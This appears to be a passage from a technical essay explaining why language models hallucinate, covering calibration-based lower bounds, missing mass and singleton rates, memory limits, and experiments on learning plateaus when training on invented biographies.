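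Kalai and Vempala also assume that, given the training data, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for people with fixed habits. If someone has eaten the same lunch in the same place every day for a year, a model can correctly predict next Tuesday's lunch, even though it has not seen that claim. The assumption also fails because facts can exclude one another. Once the training data include what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch on Tuesday, every other lunch for her that day is impossible. A relaxed version of the theorem therefore allows some unseen claims to be up to r times as likely as the average, and multiplies the third term by r.

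The remaining assumption is that no unseen claim has a higher expected frequency than any other, which keeps the missing mass from being concentrated on a few claims. Suppose a single unseen fact accounted for a missing mass of 20%, and a model grouped it with the 99 facts it had seen, giving each of the 100 claims 1%. The model would be calibrated, but it would give unseen claims only 1% of its probability instead of 20%. Kalai and Vempala have a bound that does not need this assumption, but its third term grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

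### Facts seen once are not the ones the model gets wrong

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, so one should expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The expected hallucinations are about birthdays missing from the training data, not about these singletons, which a model can store even though each appears only once. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other birthdays the training data missed. Similarly, a naturalist who has recorded many species only once should expect to find more species, but has no reason to doubt the existing records.

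Kalai and Vempala show that their bound can't be much improved by constructing a model that memorises every fact in the training data, even those that occur only once. The model divides a probability of 1 minus the singleton rate equally among the seen facts and spreads the rest equally over all unseen claims. In the example with ten sentences, the seven people's birthplaces would share 50%, or about 7% each, and unseen claims would share the other 50%. This model is very nearly calibrated when the training set is large, and its hallucination rate is never above the singleton rate. All its falsehoods are about things it never saw, so it makes no mistakes about Carla, Deng, Emil, Fatou or Goran.

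A real network may well fail to store a fact that appears only once in its training data, since rare subjects take longer to learn. The bound holds even for a learner with perfect memory, so these errors add to the ones it already covers.

The singleton rate is also a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Five of the seven distinct facts in the example (71%) occur only once, but the singleton rate is 50%. Frequently repeated facts lower the rate because they make up many of the training examples.

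### Adding prompts and "I don't know"

In the 2024 model, the language model generates text without a prompt, and its training data contain no statements like "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues add prompts and "I don't know" responses. Each prompt, such as a request for one person's birthday, has a set of valid responses and a set of errors, and "I don't know" always counts as valid. The error rate is the probability that the language model responds with an error when prompts arrive in the same mix as in the training data.

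Their proof goes through a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a prompt with a response and has to decide whether the response is valid. Half of the cases are genuine examples from the source, and the other half pair a prompt with an error picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise, where E is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. For birthdays, E is 364. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

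error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own responses clear the threshold and how often the source's responses do.

With dates, for example, the classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, so the model also generates that date more than once in 364 times when asked. Each wrong date makes up only 1/728 of the test cases, because only half of the cases are errors. The model therefore generates errors at least twice as often as the classifier wrongly accepts them.

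If the classifier instead rejects correct dates, the source is producing responses that lie below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put the same total probability there. Each prompt has at most two valid responses, and any that lie below the threshold have a probability of at most 1/364 each, so very little of that total can go to valid responses and the rest must go to errors.

If the training data don't contain someone's birthday, a calibrated model that has no information about the person gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the invented dates and wrong about the true one, which makes it wrong half the time. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 · 50% − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

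The same inequality covers errors unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it gets at least half of such cases wrong, however much text it is trained on.

### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%

For arbitrary facts, they assume that each prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random from its possible answers and independently of all the others. A singleton is now a prompt that the training data answer exactly once, and responses of "I don't know" don't count. The proof again decides the unseen answers after the algorithm has run, so on those prompts the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. This gives Theorem 2, which holds with a probability of at least 99% for N training examples:

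error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The theorem also has an upper half. There is an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model, with δ = 0, whose error rate satisfies

error rate ≤ singleton rate − (singleton rate)/(E′ + 1) + 13/√N

where E′ is the largest number of possible errors for any prompt. This algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. For all other prompts, it says "I don't know" exactly as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

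For birthdays, E and E′ are both 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the two formulas give:

| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate for any calibrated model | Highest error rate for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The term 2/E, which was 82 percentage points in the older bound, is now only half a point. At a million examples, nearly all of the amount subtracted from the singleton rate comes from (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which is 11.8 points at that size and 1.5 points at 100 million. For a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem guarantees nothing below roughly 330,000 examples.

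The term is a safety margin that the proof needs to cover unlucky samples and every possible algorithm. It doesn't imply that calibrated models trained on less data make fewer mistakes, since we should expect an error rate close to the missing mass whatever the size of the training set. Because of this margin, a small experiment can't disprove the theorem by finding an error rate somewhat below the singleton rate.

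*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of this work, published in *Nature*. It again describes next-word training as a source of statistical pressure towards hallucination.

### Does training make a model calibrated?

Both bounds subtract miscalibration, so they are weak for real models unless miscalibration is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that training on the cross-entropy loss makes δ, their measure of miscalibration, small.

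Take the responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Multiply all of those probabilities by a number s and rescale so that everything still adds up to 1. Leaving out prompts for simplicity, suppose the model gives these responses a total probability of q, while the source gives them a total of t. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

L(s) = −t ln s + ln(1 − q + sq)

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is q − t, and δ is the size of this difference. If δ isn't zero, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss. So if no small change can lower a model's loss, its δ must be zero.

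Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability above the threshold, but only 60% of the source's responses fall there. Then δ is 10%. Shrinking those probabilities until they total 60% lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats. The gain is small, but it requires only a general reduction in confidence, not new knowledge about anyone's birthday. A large network should be able to learn this adjustment easily.

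The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and training has reached a minimum. It also covers only one threshold, so a model can have δ = 0 and still be badly calibrated at others. Theorem 2 requires calibration only at that one threshold.

A bigger gap is that the calculation uses the average loss over fresh text from the source, while training lowers the average loss over the training set. The two are nearly the same if the model sees each text only once, because every text is then fresh, but they diverge if training repeats the same texts many times. Giving unseen facts a probability of zero doesn't raise the training loss, because those facts never appear in the training set. Many passes over a small data set could therefore produce a large δ, and the calibration argument doesn't rule this out.

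As evidence from a large model, both papers reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The chart shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after later training. Kalai and Vempala point out that the chart comes from a multiple-choice test, which doesn't measure calibration in their sense.

### Models that decline to answer

Language models can avoid hallucinating, although people often shorten the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to "language models must hallucinate". Kalai and Vempala note that a model that only ever writes "yay" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful model that also never hallucinates, which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". In its summary of their paper, OpenAI says they correct the misconception that hallucination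 is inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The theorem allows for this through δ. Suppose the source always gives a date, and the missing mass is 20%. A model answers correctly for everyone in the training data and says "I don't know" for everyone else, so for a fifth of the prompts it puts all its probability on a response the source never gives. Its δ is therefore 20%, which cancels the singleton rate and reduces the guaranteed error rate to zero.

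Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent errors, though. Suppose the model instead gives 90% to one arbitrary date for each unknown person. Its δ is then about 18%, so the theorem's lower bound on errors is close to zero. The model still gets 364 out of 365 unknown birthdays wrong, as many as if it had spread its probability evenly. A separate theorem by Kalai and colleagues, for questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain, contains no calibration term.

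In these arguments, calibration keeps a model that is given prompts from answering "I don't know" more often than the source does, and keeps a model that generates text without prompts from producing only facts it has seen. Guesses about unseen facts are wrong in the proofs because those facts are arbitrary, not because the model is calibrated.

This also makes the link between good prediction and hallucination looser than Kalai and Vempala's summary of their result suggests. In an appendix, they take any model and alter it so that it writes "yay" 99% of the time and behaves as before in the remaining 1%. The new model hallucinates less than 1% of the time, but its loss rises by at most 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long text. So a model can predict almost as well as the best one and hardly ever hallucinate. But training would remove such an obvious flaw, for the reason given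 in the argument about slopes. Whether later training and testing reward a model for abstaining is a separate question.

The bound also doesn't explain hallucinations about facts that the training data repeat often. Kalai and Vempala apply it to each type of fact separately. If half of all posts about lunches are singletons, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Few references to books and articles occur only once, because authors list them on their websites and several indexes repeat them, so calibration requires almost no invented references. Yet models made up references often enough that these became one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest a different cause for these, which is that the models may not have had room to store all the references.

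The bound also does not apply to facts that follow from a rule. Many real facts are partly predictable, which Kalai and Vempala list among the limitations of their analysis. They add that real documents, which each contain many facts, might allow hallucination rates below their bound.

### Replacing calibration with "innovation"

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask what makes a calibrated model hallucinate and whether giving up calibration would help. Their answer uses a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model produces a statement that isn't in its training data.

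In Kalai and Vempala's setting, every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data are all true. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse nearly holds. Let K be the largest number of facts the source could contain, and U the number of unseen statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then a model that innovates at all also hallucinates, with a probability of at least 1 − K/U. They also show that a calibrated model must innovate whenever there is any missing mass, so calibration leads to hallucination through innovation. The same bound applies to an uncalibrated model that innovates.

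With 99% certainty, the rates satisfy:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − 100K/U)

With K = 1,000 facts and U = 100 million unseen statements, falsehoods make up at least 99.9% of the innovation rate. Das and Srivastava also give a weaker bound that holds with an even higher probability, 1 − K/U. Under this bound, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, it mostly produces falsehoods because so few of those statements are facts, and if it concentrates on one, that statement is almost certainly false.

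These bounds contain no miscalibration term, don't weaken as the training set grows, and don't assume that all unseen claims have the same expected frequency. But when Das and Srivastava restate the result in terms of missing mass, they divide the missing mass by K + 1, because a calibrated model may have grouped one frequent unseen fact with up to K seen ones. This makes the guarantee much weaker. For the same 1,000 facts and 100 million unseen statements, with 1,600 training examples, a missing mass of 20% and a calibrated model, Kalai and Vempala's method guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 19.8% if the assumption about frequencies holds. Without that assumption, their method guarantees nothing, while Das and Srivastava's guarantees at least 0.02%.

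If almost all unseen statements are false and nothing distinguishes the true ones, then innovation, or saying something new, is almost the same as hallucination, or saying something false. A correct sum that nobody has written down before would also count as an innovation, but the assumptions exclude such cases. Ordinary language models give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so they all innovate to some degree, and only the rate at which they do so is informative.

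Das and Srivastava don't dispute Kalai and Vempala's theorem. They show that calibration is one sufficient reason for a model to go beyond its training data, and that any other reason would have the same effect. In the setting they share with Kalai and Vempala, a model can rule out hallucination only by never stating anything that its training data don't contain. They also cite a 2025 paper by Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, who prove in a different framework that hallucination is inevitable without assuming calibration.

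## The two accounts applied to the same example

The example has a million people, each born in a city picked at random from the same 100. A model trains on 1.61 million sentences such as "Maria Lind was born in Oslo". Each sentence gives the correct birthplace of a person picked at random from the full million. The training data also includes other kinds of facts, so the model has to learn that birthplaces are cities. The figures below count only birthplaces.

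Because the people are picked at random, the sentences miss about 20% of them, mention 32% exactly once and mention the other 48% at least twice. So 322,000 of the 1.61 million sentences are about someone who appears in no other sentence, which makes the singleton rate 20%. The missing mass is also 20%, since the 200,000 missing people are a fifth of those the source might pick next.

### One model from the plateau to the end of training

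On the plateau, the model behaves like the 100-city model. It gives each city a 1% probability for every person and is wrong 99% of the time.

In the toy model of Nichani and colleagues, a subject's weights grow at a rate proportional to its frequency, so the model should first learn the people with the most sentences. Suppose it keeps making the same guess for everyone it hasn't learned yet. It then goes through these stages:

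| Stage | People it recalls | People it guesses for | Wrong answers | Loss on new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | 1,000,000 | 99% | 4.61 nats |
| Has learned everyone with two or more sentences | 478,000 | 522,000 | 51.7% | 2.40 nats |
| Has learned everyone in the training data | 800,000 | 200,000 | 19.8% | 0.92 nats |

The error rate is always 0.99 times the share of people for whom the model guesses. Of the 99% error rate on the plateau, 79.2 percentage points come from people in the training data and 19.8 from people missing from it. More training can remove only the 79.2 points, because the model can't learn facts about people the training data never mentions.

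The 19.8% is also the main term in the upper bound in Theorem 2 of Kalai and colleagues. With 99 wrong cities for every right one, the bound is 20% − 20%/100, plus a margin of 1.0 point for unlucky samples at this corpus size. The subtracted 0.2 points account for lucky guesses. The memorising learner in their proof behaves exactly like the model in the last row.

In both accounts, the guess is therefore a city drawn from the population statistics. On the plateau, the model guesses this way even for people it has read about several times, until further training replaces the guess with recall. The ideal learner guesses only for people missing from its training data, so more passes over the same data don't help.

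A model can satisfy the bound without guessing in this way. The memorising model of Kalai and Vempala also names wrong cities for people whose birthplaces it has memorised, because it spreads its leftover probability over all unseen claims. In this world, its hallucination rate would still be about 20%, but about 80% of its falsehoods would contradict something it had memorised.

### The plateau model is calibrated

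To check the plateau model against Kalai and Vempala's definition of calibration, we need the average true probability within a group of claims. The example has 100 million claims, one for each pair of person and city. The source produces each true claim with probability one in a million and never produces a false one. If we put all the claims in one group, their average probability is one in 100 million.

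Suppose the relation-only model generates sentences without a prompt and names people as often as the source does. It picks each person with probability one in a million and then each city with probability one in a hundred, so it gives every claim a probability of exactly one in 100 million. This matches the group's average, so the model's miscalibration is zero.

The averages can also match the model's probabilities exactly when some cities are more common than others. If half of all people came from one city, for example, we could make one group per city. If the cities were equally common but some people were more famous than others, we could make one group per person. When both city frequency and fame vary, the match is generally only approximate.

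The fully trained model is calibrated too, with three groups: the 800,000 facts it recalls, the 79.2 million false claims about the same people, and the 20 million claims about people it has never seen. It is also calibrated at every stage in between, because each birthplace it learns moves one true claim and 99 false ones out of the large group in which it can't tell claims apart. A calibration test would therefore give a perfect result throughout this idealised run, while the error rate fell from 99% to 19.8%.

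So the error rate at the plateau is consistent with the theorem on calibrated models, but far above the minimum the theorem requires. For a corpus of this size, the lower bound in Theorem 2 is only 8.5%, mostly because it includes a safety margin. Even without that margin, the bound would be about 18%.

Kalai and colleagues' more general inequality gives a minimum much closer to the plateau's actual error rate of 99%. As with the unseen birthdays, the probability of every answer is just below the Is-It-Valid classifier's threshold, which is 1/99 here. The classifier therefore rejects every correct city and δ is zero, so the minimum error rate is 2 · 50% − 2/99, or 98.0%.

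The two minimums differ because Theorem 2 has to hold for every algorithm, including one with perfect memory, so it counts only people whom no algorithm could have learned about. The general inequality depends on what a particular model fails to distinguish, and the plateau model can't distinguish any right city from a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues list "poor models" as a separate cause of error from arbitrary facts. This category includes models that, like the one on the plateau, could represent the right answers but fit them badly.

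The older bound by Kalai and Vempala gives no guarantee here at 99% certainty, because its third term is 300/99, or 303 percentage points. But their underlying theorem limits how far the hallucination rate can fall short on average, and in this world that limit is 1.8 points. One point is the chance that an unseen claim about an unseen person is true. The other 0.8 is the 800,000 seen facts multiplied by the expected frequency of such a claim, one in 100 million. A calibrated model must therefore have an average hallucination rate of at least 18.2%.

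### Unlimited data or unlimited training

We can isolate the effect of the order of learning if the source supplies ten times as many sentences, about 16 million. The training data then have a 90% chance of including all million people, and the missing mass is practically zero. If training stops on the plateau, the model still gets 99% of birthplaces wrong. All these errors come from the order of learning, and Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee any of them. More training would remove them, as in Nichani and colleagues' setting.

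If the model trains on the same 1.61 million sentences indefinitely, its loss on them can fall to zero. On new sentences from the source, its average loss can't fall below 0.92 nats, because a fifth of them are about people it has never seen. Its error rate stays at 19.8%. Once the model has learned every fact in the training data, the order in which it learned them no longer matters.

### When the facts don't fit

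A model can also guess about facts it has seen many times because it has no room to store them. Theorem 7 of Nichani and colleagues isolates this cause. Their learner sees every fact and has unlimited time, but it must write down everything it has learned in B bits and later make its predictions from those bits alone. Each fact has one correct answer, picked at random from M possibilities. The theorem states, up to rounding, that

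expected loss ≥ log M · (combined frequency of all facts except the B / log M most frequent)

A fact with M equally likely answers contains log M bits of information, which is 6.64 bits for 100 cities. The proof relies on the predictions containing at most B bits of information about the facts. The expected loss on each fact is at least log M minus the information the predictions contain about it. Because the facts are independent, these amounts of information add up to at most B. The average loss is lowest when log M bits are used for the most frequent fact, then for the next most frequent, and so on until the bits run out. The loss on every remaining fact is log M, the same as for a guess from the population statistics.

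Storing all one million birthplaces takes 6.64 million bits. A model with 3.32 million bits has room for half of them, and its loss is at least 2.30 nats. If it recalls half the people and guesses for the rest, it is wrong 49.5% of the time, even though its training data include everyone and its training is complete.

Uneven frequencies make a small memory more useful. If half of the people accounted for 90% of the sentences, the model could store only those people and be wrong just 9.9% of the time. Nichani and colleagues consider a power law, in which the fact at rank x has a frequency proportional to x^(−α), with α above 1. The minimum loss then shrinks in proportion to B^(1−α), so if α is 1.5, halving the loss takes four times as many bits. Their associative memories reach this rate by storing the most frequent facts. These memories need only a few bits per parameter, up to logarithmic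 factors, so B is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

The theorem limits only the loss, and models with the same loss can have very different error rates. Suppose the 100 cities form ten regions of ten cities each. With 3.32 million bits, a model could store everyone's region but no one's city. Its loss would again be 2.30 nats, but it would be wrong 90% of the time. It could instead use the same space to store a list of all million birthplaces that contains errors. By the standard formula for lossy compression, as few as 36% of the entries could be wrong. A model that always named the city on such a list would be wrong 36% of the time, and its wrong answers would not be guesses from the population statistics.

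*The Cost of Compression* (2026) combines this kind of distortion with missing data. It proves a lower bound on errors for a learner with limited memory that has seen only some of the facts, and treats unreliable recall of seen facts as a separate source of error from guesses about unseen ones. In the example, a model with 3.32 million bits and 1.61 million sentences could store 500,000 of the 800,000 people it has seen. The 300,000 it has no room for add 29.7 percentage points to its error rate, and the 200,000 it has never seen add 19.8. The total is 49.5%, the same as when the data included everyone. As long as the model stores whole facts and its memory is full, a larger corpus doesn't lower this total, because each additional person it sees adds one to the number it has no room for.

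Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that limited storage can also make a model overconfident. They treat memorisation as membership testing, in which the model scores claims by whether they belong to the set of facts. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure that does a similar test, sometimes accepts items that aren't in the set. Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible claims, the most efficient use of limited memory is to give some false claims high confidence rather than to abstain or forget some of the facts. They also report that hallucinations persist in experiments on synthetic and real data.

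Theorem 7 uses a different measure of success, so these results don't contradict it. Its learner only has to choose among M answers to a known question, so giving each answer a probability of 1/M is a reasonable fallback. Limited storage can therefore lead to the same guess that a model makes during the plateau, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

Real models also use their parameters for much more than birthplaces. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes a 2025 result on models that learn random facts alongside more complex, structured data. As the mix changes, the best division of capacity between the two can shift abruptly. The number of bits available for birthplaces may therefore depend heavily on the rest of the training data.

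Kalai and Vempala suggest letting a model consult a database of facts while it writes, even one built entirely from the training data. In the example, a database built that way would correct errors about people whose facts the model hadn't learned yet or lacked the capacity to store, but not errors about the 200,000 people missing from the training data.

### Telling the causes apart

If a model writes that Maria Lind was born in Nairobi, we can't tell from the sentence why it is wrong. The model may still be on the plateau, her name may be missing from its training data, or it may have lacked the capacity to store her birthplace. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but all three explanations predict this, because frequent facts are quicker to learn, less likely to be missing from the data, and more worthwhile to store.

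Changing the training or the model is more informative. The table gives the predictions for the million people in the example, and each column assumes the other two causes are absent. "More sentences" means additional sentences about people picked at random from the same million. In real text, new names keep appearing, so errors from missing facts could fall much more slowly.

| Change | Order of learning | Missing facts | Limited storage |
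|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the same data | Errors fall from 99% towards zero | Errors stay at 19.8% | No improvement once the memory is full |
| Repeating every sentence equally often | Same effect as longer training | No change in errors, although the singleton rate falls to zero | No change |
| Repeating only some people's facts | The model learns those people sooner and the others later | No change | The best use of storage shifts towards those people |
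| Twice as many sentences | No change, since each person's share of the sentences stays the same | Errors fall from 19.8% to about 4% | No change |
| A larger model | The growth-rate formula makes no prediction | No change | Errors fall as more facts fit |
| A question about a never-seen name | A relation-only guess, wrong 99% of the time, however long training lasts | Wrong 99% of the time, however the model spreads its probability | Not covered by Theorem 7, whose learner sees every fact |

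## Training on invented biographies: statistics, plateau, then facts

Zucchet and colleagues ran an experiment much like the example with a million people, using real transformers. They trained language models only on generated biographies of invented people. Because they controlled every fact in the training data and how often it appeared, they could tell when a model started recalling facts instead of guessing.

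### The biographies

The dataset is adapted from one that Allen-Zhu and Li built in 2023. Each person has a unique full name, with a first and a middle name from a list of 900 and a last name from a list of 1,000. A program picks six facts about each person at random, so the facts can't be inferred from the name.

| Relation | Possible answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 nats |
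| Current city | 800 | 6.68 nats |
| University | 200 | 5.30 nats |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 nats |
| Employer | 500 | 6.21 nats |
| Birth date | about 75,000 | 11.22 nats |

There are so many birth dates because the program picks the year from a range of two centuries and chooses the month and day separately, so it can produce impossible dates such as 31 February.

Zucchet and colleagues sum the loss over all the tokens of an answer, then average over the six relations. The no-knowledge baseline is therefore the average of the last column, 6.78 nats. A model at this baseline that samples its answers will get only about 0.3% of them right.

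Each relation has 25 sentence templates, written with help from a language model. A biography contains one sentence per relation, in random order. For each person, the model trains on 20 of the 25 templates and is tested on the other five. It can't pass this test by repeating a memorised sentence, because it has to complete sentences it has never seen about that person.

Varied wording also changes what a model learns. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on a similar dataset of 120,000 people. When each person had only one biography, the model got the first token of the answer right 96% of the time on the training biographies but only 15% on reworded ones. With five biographies per person, it got 95% right on each. Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography, and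 they found that both the random order and some variety in the templates were necessary.

The default model has 44 million parameters and trains on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Training runs for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person, so practically everyone appears in the training data.

The model also has enough capacity to store the facts. The six answers about one person contain 59 bits of information, so the whole population needs 3.8 million bits. Language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, according to a measurement that Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) cite in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, which would give this model room for 88 million bits. If it still guesses about the people in its training data, it most likely hasn't learned their facts yet.

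### Three phases

The model first learns how common each answer is for each relation. This phase is very short and ends when the loss reaches the no-knowledge baseline.

The loss then stays at the baseline while the model makes relation-only predictions, which are hardly ever right.

Finally, the loss drops below the baseline and the accuracy climbs from near zero, while the model also becomes overconfident about held-out subjects.

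Zucchet and colleagues repeated the experiment with populations from 4,000 to 256,000 people. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to population size. A run of 16,000 steps includes 512 biographies of each person when the population is 4,000, but only eight when it is 256,000.

The three phases also appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. Larger models with 163 million and 400 million parameters went through them too, and the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. The phases also appeared in Hawk, a recurrent model, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The main result is an average over five runs with different random seeds, but most of the other experiments used only one seed.

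### Two explanations that predict the same growth

Zucchet and colleagues suggest two explanations for the plateau. One is that the model needs to see several biographies of the same person. A single biography of Maria Lind that names Oslo doesn't show whether the city depends on her name or is just another city from the list. Only a later biography of her that also names Oslo suggests that it depends on her name.

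The other explanation is that training has reached a point where the gradient nearly vanishes, as it does on the toy model's plateau. The model would then make slow progress no matter how much evidence the data contained.

They take the near-linear growth of the plateau as support for the first explanation, because each person reappears less often in a larger population. But the toy model of Nichani and colleagues predicts the same growth, even though each of its training steps covers every fact, which leaves no gap between repetitions.

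An even simpler model gives a similar result. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, represent each fact in an associative memory by a vector that has a part in common with all the other facts and a part of its own. They study what happens when a trained memory learns a new set of facts, but this piece of the algebra applies whenever a network learns many facts at once. For n facts whose vectors overlap by an amount c, the network's internal state h for fact i changes approximately as follows:

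rate of change of h(i) = −(1/n) · (error on fact i) − c · (average error over all facts)

With 64,000 facts and an overlap of 0.5, the average error counts 32,000 times as much as a fact's own error. The network therefore first learns what the facts have in common, such as which answers are likely. After that, the errors on different facts point in different directions and cancel out in the average. This leaves only the fact's own error, whose weight of 1/n shrinks as the number of facts, n, grows.

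We should expect the plateau to grow in proportion to the population under both explanations, so Zucchet and colleagues had to intervene in the training to choose between them.

### Replacing a model's attention

Earlier studies of factual recall in language models describe a route from the name to the answer. An early attention layer collects the parts of the name at the position of the last name. This step matters because each first name belongs to about 71 of the 64,000 people, so no single part of a name identifies anyone. The feed-forward layers then look up what the model has stored about the person. A late attention layer picks out the fact that the relation calls for and brings it to the position just before the answer. (The feed-forward layers aren't indispensable. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer without any on 4,000 invented people, and it recalled every fact.)

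When the model gets an answer wrong during training, the error signal travels back along the same attention connections to the tokens that contributed to the prediction. If the late layer puts little attention on the name, most of the signal goes to irrelevant tokens, and the parameters that should store the person's facts hardly change.

If this is what causes the plateau, a model that has the right attention from the start should learn much faster. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call attention patching:

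1. They train a reference model and save copies of it at various points, from before the first step to the end of training.
2. They start training a second model from the same initial parameters.
3. They give the second model and one of the saved copies the same biographies. In every layer, they replace the second model's attention weights with those of the saved copy.
4. The saved copy stays frozen, while the second model learns everything else as usual.

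When the saved copy came from after the reference model's plateau, the second model had no plateau. Later copies generally worked better than earlier ones, and most of the improvement occurred across copies saved during the plateau. The reference model was therefore changing a great deal while its loss stayed flat.

The copies from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception, because learning was significantly slower with their attention than with that of an untrained model. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that at this stage the model attends mostly to the words that express the relation, which are all it needs to predict the population statistics. Attention weights in an ordinary transformer add up to 1, so more attention to "was born in" leaves less for "Maria Lind".

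Measurements of the reference model's attention support this explanation. When predicting the first token of an answer, the model paid little attention to the name early in training, then increasingly more during the plateau. The early layer that collects the parts of the name was already doing so within a few hundred steps, so it can't have caused the delay. Zucchet and colleagues caution that these measurements are only correlational, and that attention to a token has no effect if the token passes on no information.

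The patching experiment is stronger evidence because it tests how changing the attention affects learning. The second model began with no stored facts and had to be trained on each person's biographies like any other model, yet it had no plateau. So the need for several biographies per person can't fully explain the plateau.

Repeated biographies may still be part of the explanation. The saved attention came from a model that had already trained through the plateau, so the second model didn't have to learn that names matter. Without this help, a model can learn that only from people who appear more than once. On this reading, the two explanations fit together, because the repeated biographies provide the evidence that changes the model's attention.

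Hawk's plateau suggests that any architecture, with or without attention, has to build some connection between the name and the answer before it can efficiently learn who was born where.

### Whether attention or memory changes first

Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the attention needed for recall develops before the feed-forward layers store the facts. A simpler setup, however, suggests that a small amount of storage has to come first. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) give a model a sequence of T random vectors with d components each. The correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The model must learn both the matrix and which position to attend to.

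At first, the model spreads its attention evenly over all T vectors, and its matrix is zero. Paying more attention to the right vector doesn't help yet, because multiplying it by zero gives zero. The matrix has to move a little towards the correct one before the attention can start to learn. From then on, each speeds up the other's learning, as the weights do in the toy model of Nichani and colleagues, and the loss drops sharply after a long plateau. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to T√d.

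This is consistent with the patching experiment. The model can store a little in memory first, then develop the attention, and then learn most of the facts. If the experimenter supplies the attention, the slow middle step disappears.

Wang and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer, holding attention fixed while the model records which answers tend to occur with each token. It updates a token's record only when that token appears. Words such as "born" appear in a large share of all biographies, so their records settle early, when the records for a particular name have barely begun to change. This would produce the same stage of relation-only prediction, so a plateau could occur without any change in attention.

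In their equations, however, the size of each update also depends on how much attention the token gets, so more attention to names would speed up learning about people, as it did in the patching experiment. In both accounts, frequency explains why the model learns the relation first, and attention affects how much longer it takes to learn about individual people.

Their theory also predicts that, over a longer period, tokens that occur with many different answers will end up with less attention than tokens that occur with only a few. In their one-layer models, the correlation between a token's attention and the variety of its answers was below −0.8. More varied biographies give each template word a wider range of answers, which should shift the model's attention to names. This may be why their 160-million-parameter model did much better on reworded sentences when trained on five biographies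 per person.

### When some people are better known than others

In the default experiment, every person appears equally often. Zucchet and colleagues also tried populations in which the person at rank i appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−α). Setting α to 0 gives the default, and raising it makes the distribution more uneven.

If α is 0.7 and there are 64,000 people, a run of 16,000 steps includes about 23,000 biographies of the best-known person and about 10 of the least-known. The top 1,000 people, less than 2% of the population, account for about a quarter of the biographies.

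The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, at every population size tested. Making the population more uneven than that lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to a handful of people.

Uneven frequencies shorten the plateau but slow the learning that follows, because the people with the fewest biographies take the longest to learn. Equal frequencies are therefore best once the model has begun to recall facts. How uneven the frequencies should be overall depends on how much of the training the plateau would otherwise take up. The value of α that gave the lowest final loss was higher with more people or fewer training steps.

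Zucchet and colleagues also trained a model on biographies of 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else. Over 16,000 training steps, this meant about 89 biographies for each celebrity and about 11 for each of the others. At the end of training, the model answered correctly and confidently about the celebrities, but its accuracy on the others was about 50%. A model can therefore be past the plateau for well-known people while still getting half of the facts about everyone else wrong.

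The model of sparse attention offers a reason why repetition shortens the plateau. Suppose that a fraction p of the training examples have the same vector in the important position. The model quickly learns what to do with this vector, and this is enough to draw its attention to the right place. It then learns about all the other vectors faster. The length of the plateau is proportional to

T√d / √( p²d + (1 − p)² )

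With d = 64, repeating one vector in 20% of the examples shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.8. The benefit appears even on test examples without the repeated vector, but it doesn't last, because the model eventually learns more slowly from uneven data.

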